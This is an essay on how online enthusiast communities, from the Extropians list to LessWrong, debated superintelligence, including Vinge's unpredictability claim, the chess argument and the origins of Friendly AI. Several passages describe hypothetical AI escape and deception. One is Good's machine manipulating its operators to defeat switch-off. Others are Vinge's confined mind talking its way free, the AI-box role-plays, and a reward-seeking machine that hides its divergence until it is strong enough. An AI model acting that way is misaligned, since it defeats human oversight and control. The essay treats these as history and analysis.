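# How Enthusiast Online Communities Have Framed Superintelligence Since the Early 2000s

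## The communities, their vocabulary and what they inherited

A superintelligence is a mind, usually a machine, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. One example would be a machine that did the work of physicists, lawyers and negotiators much better than the best of them do. A chess program is too narrow to count, however well it plays.

Enthusiasts, most of them with no professional stake in the subject, have argued online about superintelligence since the early 1990s, first on mailing lists and later on blogs and web forums. They repeatedly argued about whether anyone could predict what a superintelligence would do, whether a single one would come to dominate the world, and whether it would try to preserve itself. The lists matter because there were few other places at the time to argue about these questions at length. Lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*,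 credited the oldest list with hundreds of discussions containing ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel, among others, later developed in public. Lukeprog is the user name of Luke Muehlhauser, who was not a neutral judge, since he then ran an institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded. Outsiders also cannot check his claim for the list's first years, because those posts remain private.

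The communities passed on both arguments and frames. A frame is a way of presenting a subject that selects what counts as the problem, its cause and its remedy. For example, two people looking at the same crash statistics might disagree about how to reduce road deaths, because one blames careless drivers and wants stricter licensing while the other blames badly designed junctions and wants them rebuilt. Similarly, two people could agree on every technical fact about superintelligence and still disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks the main danger is that it will come too late, as people go on dying of curable diseases, will want to build it fast, but someone who thinks the main danger is a machine with the wrong goals will want to understand goals before building anything.

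Many early participants were transhumanists, who thought people should use technology to go beyond the present human limits of lifespan, body and mind. One example is cryonics, in which a company freezes a customer's body after death in the hope that later medicine can revive it. According to The Observer (1995), the philosopher Max More was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics firm Alcor. He described his outlook as a "rational transhumanism" and expected brain implants and robot bodies fairly soon. More and his friend Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, built a movement around these hopes and named it after "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy. Its members were called Extropians, and the online history begins with their mailing list.

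### Turing, Good and Vinge

The central ideas are older than the internet, which affects how much credit the forums deserve for them. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think. In the passage that lukeprog reprints, he went further, saying that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines "to take control". He offered little support for this beyond saying that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Turing was himself borrowing from Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*, which he mentioned to his listeners.

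I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, sketched a mechanism in 1959 and gave it its usual form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. In an intelligence explosion, a machine improves its own design, and each improvement makes the next one easier.

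Good's argument depends on how the time needed to design each new machine changes from one generation to the next. Suppose the first machine takes twelve months to design its successor, and each successor takes half as long as the one before. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, never passes 24, so any number of generations fits into two years. (In general, if the first design takes time *T* and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, the total stays below *T*/(1 − *r*) whenever *r* is less than 1.) If improvements instead get harder to find, so that each generation takes a fifth longer than the last, the total grows without limit, and the machines may improve slowly enough for people to keep up. Good's premises imply the first step, a machine that designs a better machine, but not whether *r* is above or below 1. Much of the later disagreement about the speed of takeoff, the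 passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, is about something like the value of *r*.

In 1959, as lukeprog quotes him, Good wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 he had also considered switching off the power as a safeguard and judged it inadequate. He argued that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs, then replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. Some thirty years later, members of the mailing lists took up much the same problem under the name Friendly AI.

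The word "singularity" reached the enthusiasts mainly through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vinge (1993) used it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that ordinary forecasting fails. An actuary projecting pensions for 2060, for example, assumes that people will still work, retire and die at roughly the ages they do today, and she would have no basis for a forecast if minds far beyond hers were running the economy by then. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had felt this first, as "an opaque wall across the future". He traced the term to a remark by John von Neumann, but thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence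 of the singularity.

He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He observed that people usually pictured an AI project, but he thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier. He would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that was still open at the end of 2026. He also allowed that it might never arrive, because if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware progress could level off well short of the brain's computing power.

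Vinge also did not believe that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He compared it to a person confined at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. This example involves only what he called weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind running fast. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, and he doubted that a thousand years of thinking at a dog's level would add up to one human insight. The example is persuasive about ability, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, and whether a machine would want to became a long argument. Vinge did not expect laws to help either. He argued that the competitive advantage of automation is so great that a country which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. In 1998, the Extropians discussed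 his claim about prediction with him directly.

### The venues and the people

The Extropians were using this vocabulary before the 1993 paper. One of them, Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the singularity. By the end of the decade, the word meant an activist working to bring the singularity about or to make it go well.

| Venue | Dates | What it was |
|---|---|---|
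| Extropians list | From 1991; successor list, extropy-chat, from 2003 | Transhumanist mailing list of the Extropy Institute |
| Singularitarian list | From April 1999 | Mailing list for practical projects, with vetted members |
| SL4 | From March 2000 or earlier; nearly silent by 2011 | Moderated mailing list for advanced discussion of the singularity |
| wta-talk | Early 2000s | Mailing list of the World Transhumanist Association |
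| KurzweilAI.net | From 2001 | Website of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, with news, essays and a forum |
| Overcoming Bias | From 2006 | Blog of the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky and others |
| r/singularity | From 2008 | Open forum on the discussion site Reddit |
| LessWrong | From 2009 | Community blog that Yudkowsky founded |

More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, was unsure whether the Extropians list began in 1991 or 1992. More (2001), in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, confirmed that "Perry" (the programmer Perry Metzger) had started it, and referred readers to the 1991 entry in the institute's own history. The Singularitarian list's charter gives its launch date as Sunday, March 11th, 1999, but that day was a Thursday. The covering announcement gives April 11th, which was a Sunday, so the charter's month is almost certainly a mistake.

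SL4 was active by March 2000, so the 2001 start date given in many accounts is wrong. *Re: washington post article* (Greg A, 2000) replies to a message that another member sent to the SL4 address on 12 March 2000. That message was a copy of a newspaper story about Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that new technologies could bring about something like human extinction within two generations. In October 2000 Yudkowsky, in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, told the Extropians that he and Goertzel had been trading comments on SL4. Earlier messages may exist, so SL4 may have started before March 2000.

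The Extropians list drew programmers, philosophers, economists and many libertarians. Bostrom and Hanson posted there, as did Yudkowsky, then a self-taught teenager. Other posters included Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, whose ideas about digital money influenced Bitcoin. The list was busy and sometimes exasperating. Its managers had already tried ratings for posts and quotas for posters in 1993, without success.

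Yudkowsky set up the Singularitarian list in response to what he disliked about the Extropians list, which he called its "original parent". In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) recorded three repeated complaints about the older list: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He would admit people who had "time, brains, influence, or money" to contribute. Because brains were in better supply than money, he expected to relax the standards for any millionaire who was mildly interested. The new list's stated aim was to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. Members were not to discuss ethics at any length, or whether a given future was desirable in principle, and he referred anyone who wanted to do so back to the Extropians list. By ruling out debate over whether the singularity was a good thing, he in effect made its desirability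 a premise of the list.

People usually moved between venues gradually, belonging to several at once and carrying arguments between them. In April 2001, *Re: Making HAL Your Pal* (Arctic Fox, 2001) directed Extropians readers to SL4's public archive for recent discussion of open-source AI and how to handle the media. SL4 held its first live chat in February 2002 on the Extropy Institute's server. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) invited the Extropians but warned them that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, and that its members preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again.

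Discussion then moved from email to blogs, partly because people had to subscribe to a mailing list before they could take part. At least one writer commented on Overcoming Bias instead because he thought his readers would not bother to subscribe. Wei Dai, who ran a list of his own, told its members that he now spent most of his online discussion time on LessWrong. By 2011 a member who wanted to close SL4 estimated that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active. It is much harder to say how far the readers of KurzweilAI.net and r/singularity overlapped with the list veterans.

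### What survives

The public record of the Extropians' list starts in 1996, five years into the list's life. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and lukeprog judged it nearly impossible to get permission from everyone involved. He first put the end of the private period at 1998, but conceded that he had probably got the year wrong after Wei Dai found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the public files. The early posts are still in private hands. In June 1999 Yudkowsky briefly believed that nobody had kept the first five years, and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Max More told him to relax, writing that he had practically all of it and believed that at least a couple of others did too.

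From that point on the archive is large, with about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors on the old list over roughly eight years. That averages 65 messages per author, though a few people surely wrote far more. Wei Dai put up a mirror because the original site blocked search engines. More recently an enthusiast, with an AI model's help, built an interface that lets readers search the messages and follow a thread or a single author. It also includes the successor list, which brings the total to about 256,000 messages over some twenty years. The archive has a gap of about a year and a half between the two lists, and most of the links in the old messages are dead. SL4 also survives in mirrors.

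In one mirror of the Singularitarian announcement, the list's name is missing from the opening line, presumably because software that stripped out addresses also removed the name. A second copy of Yudkowsky's text still has the charter's web address.

Other gaps are harder to fill. On the Singularitarian list, every post not marked "public" was semi-confidential, and members were not supposed to quote it or even discuss its ideas with friends. The list's rules are therefore much better preserved than its conversations. Most private email is also gone, along with whatever people settled at conferences and over dinner. Yudkowsky closed his messages in 1999 with a standing disclaimer: "I'm not telling you everything I think I know." The archives also record only the people who posted. Someone who read the Extropians list for years without posting, then went to work on AI or gave money to it,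 would leave no trace there, so it is hard to estimate the lists' audience from their contents.

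## Can a superintelligence be predicted? An argument on the Extropians list in 1998

In 1998 Hanson complained that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to work out what might lie beyond Vinge's "opaque wall". He cited Anders Sandberg, another transhumanist on the list, who thought the phrase "we cannot predict anything" ended inquiry much as "It is the Will of God" does for believers.

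In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson describes the remedy he tried, which was to invite 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, among them the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. Thirteen sent comments, though none of those three did. Vinge replied, and then anyone on the Extropians list could join in from 6 to 20 September. Hanson put fifteen of the posts on his website. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted comments by eight of the contributors as a book chapter.

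### The horizon claim

The horizon claim is that lesser minds cannot foresee what much greater minds will do. Vinge supported it mainly by analogy, writing that people would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand people. "Posthumans" was the list's word for minds that have outgrown the human. He also reasoned that posthumans might copy and merge pieces of themselves, or share thoughts at far higher bandwidth than speech allows. He doubted that ideas such as good and evil would mean much unless minds were separate and exchanged little information.

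Bostrom pointed out that the claim, taken literally, means that people cannot learn anything about the world after the singularity, not just that they know little about it. If so, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help.

The physicist Michael Nielsen thought it was ridiculous to claim literally that nothing about a superintelligence could be predicted. He argued that predicting something only means giving some outcomes higher probabilities than others. Nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but an informed person could give it a very high probability. Nielsen then listed things that even a dominant AI could not do, such as signalling faster than light or efficiently solving certain problems that computer scientists have proved intractable. These examples refute the literal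 claim but help little in predicting how a superintelligence would treat people, and Nielsen admitted that he was unsure how much anyone could say about its social and political effects.

### Insects, growth rates and firms

The list had discussed some of this in July. Hanson had offered a paper deriving predictions about life after the singularity from first principles, and had argued that knowledge of the future grows gradually. People in 1998 knew more about the year 2098 than people in 1898 had, so he saw no point beyond which people knew nothing about the future. Dan Clemmensen replied that the paper assumed several superintelligences that wanted to expand, whereas a superintelligence might conclude from introspection that all such minds would prefer to merge. He thought the only relevant thing people had learned since 1898 was that a singularity was likely.

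Hal Finney, who posted his contribution the next day and sent it again in September, argued that people might draw some simple conclusions about posthumans without coming close to following their thoughts. He was responding to a popular comparison, that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects. This seems to imply that people can understand nothing about posthumans, since insects understand nothing about people. Finney objected that insects probably do not understand anything at all, so their failure to understand people shows little. He thought a fairer test was whether an insect's built-in model of the world works when the insect meets a person, and it often does. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, which is a successful prediction because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living with humans.

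This is a good reply to the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing, but it gives less reason to trust the predictions people most want to make. Natural selection fitted the butterfly's rule to large animals over millions of years, and a person with a net behaves enough like other large animals for the rule to work. No similar process has fitted human intuitions to posthumans. The rule also fails when people do something no other animal does, such as spraying a field with insecticide.

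Hanson wanted to know what would produce the change Vinge expected and how anyone would measure it. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) told the list that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Hanson now saw timing as the central issue. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that their descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge suggested that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge supported this with another analogy. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, people adapt much faster because they can try things out in their heads, and computers would run such trials faster still.

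Hanson paraphrased this as the claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and tested it against economic growth. Growth had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, while human brains ran at the same speed. Computers had since become vastly faster, but growth had not increased much. Finney suggested that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking power to affect the growth figures. Hanson replied that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy might double every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge. His demand for a measure was fair, because without one nobody could say what would count against the claim. He and Yudkowsky returned to the question of speed in 2008.

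Damien Sullivan, a student at Caltech, argued on 13 September that superhuman minds already existed. He had heard that no one person fully understood a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet firms made both. A chief executive was only human, he argued, but her decisions drew on more prior work than any one person could do, and their consequences were also beyond one person. Companies in Silicon Valley constantly formed, broke up and recombined, much as the list's members imagined future minds would. Sullivan thought linking brains directly might make this process more efficient but would not fundamentally change it. He allowed that people might dissolve into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities" that no novelist could portray, even if an economist would see only a modest rise in national product.

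If firms count as superhuman, then people predict superhuman minds every day. Investors who could not design a wing can still forecast that Boeing will try to sell aircraft. But much of their success comes from knowing that firms consist of people, who work at human speed and want familiar things like salaries. That knowledge might not help them predict a superintelligent machine.

In his invited comment, Sullivan argued more ambitiously that a broad-minded person could understand any idea a posthuman had, given enough time and data, because a person with enough paper can carry out any computation step by step. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this "flat wrong". He imagined a process that no machine with fewer than a quintillion (10^18) internal states could reproduce. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, ten thousand times too few to represent it, so a person could work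 through every step and still not understand what the process was doing. This seems right about understanding, but Yudkowsky did not think it settled whether people could predict how such minds would behave. He wrote that he might even bet that whatever humans could observe of them would follow a few simple rules.

### Vinge's answer

Vinge sent the list a short statement on 16 September that reduced his view to two points. He thought superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that this left the character of the posthuman world entirely open, and that he liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so.

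He then ranked his scenarios by how likely they had seemed to him the previous day. The most likely was a very hard, or extremely fast, takeoff from large numbers of small computers working together. Second was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Tied for third were the amplification of human intelligence and a gentle merging of humanity and its machines into one planetary organism, which he called Metaman after a book by Gregory Stock.

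Vinge took the second scenario seriously. In his replies to the invited comments, he imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that no singularity could happen. They might cite a law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under such a law, a second thousandfold increase in computing power would add no more than the first. He also wrote that if engineers began to get results from their most powerful machines by "non-deterministic, biological approaches", the singularity was probably coming. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming line by line, fit that description fairly well.

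Vinge separated a mild version of the horizon claim from a strong one. He still found the mild version, the second of his two points, very credible. In the strong version, superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson had objected that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, while humans can, and already know a good deal about minds in general. Vinge admitted that he did not have "any killer argument" against this objection. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he had come to find a more level-headed picture plausible, in which a superhuman's conscious self is not much deeper than a person's and draws on extraordinarily good intuition. He also wrote that if takeoff turned out to be slow, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

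Hanson gave up about half an hour after forwarding Vinge's statement to the list, writing "O.K. Uncle." He said he had assumed that Vinge had a specific enough concept to hold people's attention, but that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Five days earlier, when Hanson had complained that everyone preferred to discuss their own singularity, Yudkowsky had replied that Vinge's idea was correct but that nobody could debate it without a specific model. On 18 September Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the singularity appears to each man "after the profession of he who saw it", to the economist as economics and to the nanotechnologist as nanotechnology. Mitchell Porter then announced that he had settled all the open questions by flipping a coin.

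Hanson was probably too pessimistic about the result. He did not get the analysis of timing he wanted, but by the end the best-known defender of the horizon claim no longer insisted on its literal form.

### The chess argument

Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the question ten years later in *Belief in Intelligence*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Whichever of them is about to play, a weak player can only guess the best move, and the guess will be the same for both. The belief affects only the weak player's forecast of the result, by raising the probability of a win for Kasparov.

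Predicting who will win a chess game can be much easier than predicting the moves. Suppose, for illustration, that an onlooker has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of Kasparov's moves. The chance of guessing all forty moves in a game is (1/4)^40, or about one in a trillion trillion. The same onlooker can reasonably be 95 per cent sure that Kasparov will win.

This is different from the unpredictability of dice. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, posted a day earlier, Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that picks chess moves at random, giving each move the probability that an onlooker thinks Kasparov would play it. The onlooker is exactly as unsure of the machine's next move as of Kasparov's. But the onlooker should expect the machine to do much worse, because it will sometimes choose a bad move that Kasparov would never play. A surprising move from Kasparov is a sign that he has seen something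 the onlooker missed.

Yudkowsky's second example was a lift to the airport from a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can confidently predict the destination without being able to predict a single turn, but he has to believe that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the roads.

One reader objected that a pinball takes an unpredictable path and always ends up in the hole, although gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that someone who knows the odds at every bumper can work out where the ball will finish, but that knowing the odds of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict the result without also knowing that he is trying to win. A third saw no mystery, because the same is true of a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the temperature is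 easy to forecast. The thermostat makes the argument less surprising but doesn't refute it. For both Kasparov and the thermostat, the prediction depends on knowing the system's goal and that it is good enough to reach it.

The argument therefore needs the player's goal as an input, as Yudkowsky said himself: the outcome is predictable "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals". If someone secretly paid Kasparov to lose, his skill would make a defeat nearly certain, and an onlooker who knew only how good he was would be confidently wrong. In general, the probability of an outcome *O* is

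P(*O*) = Σ P(*g*) × P(*O* | *g*),

where the sum runs over the goals *g* that the system might have. Greater intelligence pushes P(*O* | *g*) towards 1 when *O* is what goal *g* calls for, but it does nothing to tell an observer which goal the system has. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, each leading to a different outcome. A clumsy system that reaches its goal 60 per cent of the time produces the first outcome with probability 0.3, and one that reaches it 99 per cent of the time does so with probability 0.495. However capable the system becomes, the figure never rises above one half.

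### Unpredictable, yet certain to kill everyone?

Critics have accused enthusiasts of contradicting themselves by claiming that nobody can predict a superintelligence while predicting that it will kill everyone. Hopeful forecasts have the same problem. In *Extropianism*, a hobbyist's introduction to the movement, Robert Munafo describes the singularity as a point beyond which people can have no useful understanding, then reports a general belief that superintelligence will solve all the world's problems.

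The usual reply is the chess argument. Contributors to Arbital, a reference site on AI safety to which Yudkowsky contributed, used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being less sure of an agent's exact actions but more sure of their final result. Someone in that state can consistently say that a superintelligence would defeat humanity by some means nobody has thought of.

The reply works for people who hold the mild version of the horizon claim, but not for those who hold the strong version, because if people can know nothing about a superintelligence, they cannot rule out any behavior, including inaction. Even for the mild version, the reply shows only that a forecast of doom is consistent with the claim. To show that doom is likely, a forecaster also has to make a case about the superintelligence's goals, and in 1998 the list's members disagreed about those. Bostrom expected a superintelligence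 to keep its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. His only doubt about one that wanted nothing except to turn the universe into park benches was that he could not imagine why anyone would build it.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky reduced humanity's fate to three yes-or-no questions: whether superintelligences would need people's atoms for anything, whether they would value people, and, if they did, whether they would upgrade them by force. If the first answer was yes and the second no, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and concluded that he did not have "the vaguest idea". He thought he could list the main outcomes but not predict which would occur, and the chess argument supports little more than that when the goal is unknown. Many later forecasters of doom have tried to solve this problem by arguing that an observer would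 not need to know a machine's goal, because very different goals would lead to the same dangerous subgoals.

### A proof of unpredictability

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to prove the horizon claim formally. He set out to show that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

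The proof's weak step is the inference that anyone who can predict a program's decisions must be as smart as the program. If the program is deterministic, an engineer with a second copy can feed it the same inputs and see what the original will do, without being as smart as the program. Yampolskiy cites the result that people cannot predict some complex programs without running them, but this does not rule out running them in advance. In practice the engineer would rarely know all the inputs beforehand, so the conclusion may well hold for a machine operating in the outside world. But the proof does not establish that conclusion, and is probably better read as a short statement of Vinge's intuition.

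The theorem would also be much narrower than the literal horizon claim. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still predict better than chance, and that outcomes can be predictable when actions are not. He concludes that unpredictability makes 100 per cent safe AI impossible but still allows for safer AI, because people can predict some things about the systems they design. He also discusses what Arbital's contributors called Vinge's Principle, which says that someone who designs an agent smarter than themselves has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

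People can sometimes avoid the problem by checking the result. Suppose someone asks a machine for two smaller numbers whose product is a given 600-digit number. She may have no idea how the machine will look for them, but she can check its answer by multiplying the two numbers.

Vinge had suggested in 1998 that after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if people could state it and objectively measure success. Finding the two factors is such a goal, but a test of whether a machine treats people well is much harder to write.

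## The SL4 list and the turn from speed to safety, 1999–2006

When Yudkowsky opened the Singularitarian list in spring 1999, he saw no need for such a test, because he expected a superintelligence to work out for itself how to treat people. The members' job was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. In *Singularitarians policy*, Yudkowsky (1999) told people who asked to join only as readers that the list would have no lurkers, "only Singularitarians", though those who were just curious might get a weekly summary.

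Within days Lyle Burkhead posted a parody to the Extropians list. He copied the charter almost word for word but replaced the singularity with "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying machines that turns everything it touches into more goo. His "Gooies" wanted to bring this about "as fast as possible", and their projects included writing AI programs "designed to be evil and uncontrollable". The parody works with so few changes because members who may not discuss whether their goal is desirable could pursue a terrible goal as efficiently as a good one.

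### Why the hurry?

Yudkowsky was very confident that summer. In July he wrote that the Singularitarians hoped that with enough intelligence "everything falls into place". When another Extropian later described the singularity as a sea of turmoil, Yudkowsky answered that it would be over "before anyone has time to panic", given a worldwide computer network, some open-source code and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory.

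Yudkowsky (1999) explained the hurry in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he posted to several lists on 1 January 2000. He thought nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, probably in a war, and that a superintelligence could prevent this only if it came first. He therefore wanted a "seed AI" by 2010, and preferably by 2005. This was a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself. Under his plan, volunteers would write its core as open-source software, and an industry would grow up around AI that helped programmers find their mistakes.

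He also planned for opposition. Ideally, politicians would not interfere, and "citadels of technophobia" would be worrying about something else. He thought Singularitarians should resist any government attempt to regulate AI, and evade the rules if they lost. Some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China.

The argument for speed was therefore already an argument about safety. If each year of delay carries a risk *d* that something else destroys humanity, and a year of extra work on the AI lowers the risk from the AI itself by *s*, then waiting makes sense only if *s* is greater than *d*. In 1999 Yudkowsky treated the AI's own risk as zero, which made *s* zero and ruled out any delay. He framed extinction as the problem, nanotechnology as its cause and AI as the remedy. Over the next three years he came to see AI as a likely cause of extinction.

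### Shock level 4

Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the SL4 list's first message to 6 February 2000. The list took its name from a scale that Yudkowsky had devised. A person's "shock level" is the most extreme future technology they can contemplate without shock. Level 4 meant superhuman intelligence and everything that might follow from it. Yudkowsky explained in October 2000 that people at level 2 should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He put New Agers at around minus 3, since pyramids could still impress them. He complained that nearly everyone used the scale to measure what fascinated people, when he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them.

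Enthusiasts also saw the scale as a way to win people over. In *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, called the scale a key tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate shaping of ideas so that they spread. The institute suggested that careful wording could move people up the scale, but added that it was not endorsing any level as correct.

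Yudkowsky had approved each member of the Singularitarian list, but on SL4 the name and topic rules seem to have been the main filter. Someone who found superintelligence absurd or terrifying had little reason to subscribe, so members avoided many beginners' questions. They probably also missed some good objections, because people can be calm about an idea without having good reasons to believe it.

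On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013. The Institute developed alongside SL4, where Yudkowsky announced drafts, reported on its progress and described the staff it needed. According to Timelines, the Institute's tax form gave its purpose as to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By September, Yudkowsky had marked much of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete. He now thought a small private team might be able to build a seed AI, so he no longer needed an open-source project or a new industry.

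### From "build it soon" to "build it Friendly"

The word "Friendly" was new, and reflected a change of mind that Yudkowsky described in a series of blog posts in 2008. He wrote the posts to teach readers how to admit a mistake, so his account may be neater than what happened. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he wrote that in 1997 he had believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. The one exception he saw was that if life had no meaning, a superintelligence might find nothing that it ought to do. He thought he could ignore that case because nothing would then be right or wrong anyway.

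In 2000 it struck Yudkowsky that some people might prefer not to be killed even if life was meaningless, and would therefore have a reason to oppose his project. Atkins, who was paying for the Institute, was probably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want someone who was helping him to regret it. So he began to work out how a programmer could give a machine a morality, in case it did not find one on its own.

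The nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems that make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Because such systems might improve far beyond the human level, Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that depends on the machine having limited intelligence or believing something false. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force. In role-plays in 2002, he played a confined AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out, but the players withheld the transcripts.

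He wanted the machine to share people's underlying aims, so that nobody would have to give it a rule for every situation. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, and each believes its own side is safer. A traffic-control AI that shared their aim could look at the evidence and choose the safer side, even if its programmers had chosen the wrong one. The example is easy because the parties disagree only about the facts. It helps less with a dispute such as euthanasia, where people may still disagree once they know all the facts.

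Yudkowsky also considered a sceptic's example in which someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and it turns the solar system into computers to work on the proof, killing everyone. He answered that anyone who hears this story knows at once that the machine has done something unfriendly. He added that if programmers could build a machine that fully understood what its human audience understands, they might not need to compromise on the design. By the time Hibbard gave him a similar answer, Yudkowsky no longer found it reassuring.

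Yudkowsky later wrote in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that he had still only half changed his mind in 2001. Friendly AI was, by his account, a contingency plan added to an unchanged strategy of starting to code as soon as the money arrived. His writing from the time supports this. When he revised *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) in April 2001, he recalled having once been sure "that superintelligent meant super-ethical", but added in brackets that this was "probably true".

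Yudkowsky dated the real break to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 designs and saw what they would have done if built. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he had never quite believed that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had thought that if he followed the rules of science, meant well and ran the best project available, things would turn out all right. He now saw that the best available project could still kill everyone, and that the only safe course had been to stop and say, "I'm not ready."

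Shane Legg, a reader who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, pointed out a drawback of stopping. He thought that working out how to make an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so anyone who insisted on doing the safety work first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. That is a good reason not to launch an unsafe machine of one's own, but it doesn't address what to do about unsafe machines built by others.

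### Machines that love us

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a much simpler design in a computer graphics journal. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this recogniser into a far more intelligent machine as its source of reward. The machine would use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Since human happiness would be the reward, Hibbard expected the machine to feel "unconditional love for all humans".

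In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected on SL4 that a euphoria drug would satisfy such a machine, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He argued that the design would appear to work while the machine was too weak to replace people, and that the machine would give no warning once it could.

Hibbard replied that only a crude stimulus-response device would behave like that. He argued that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world and learn that happiness goes with friends, freedom, enough food and a loving family. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice rewarded him, but that he had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This example assumes the point in dispute, because Hibbard already cared about his wife and listened to her voice to learn how she was, while Yudkowsky worried that a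 machine rewarded for the voice would care only about the voice.

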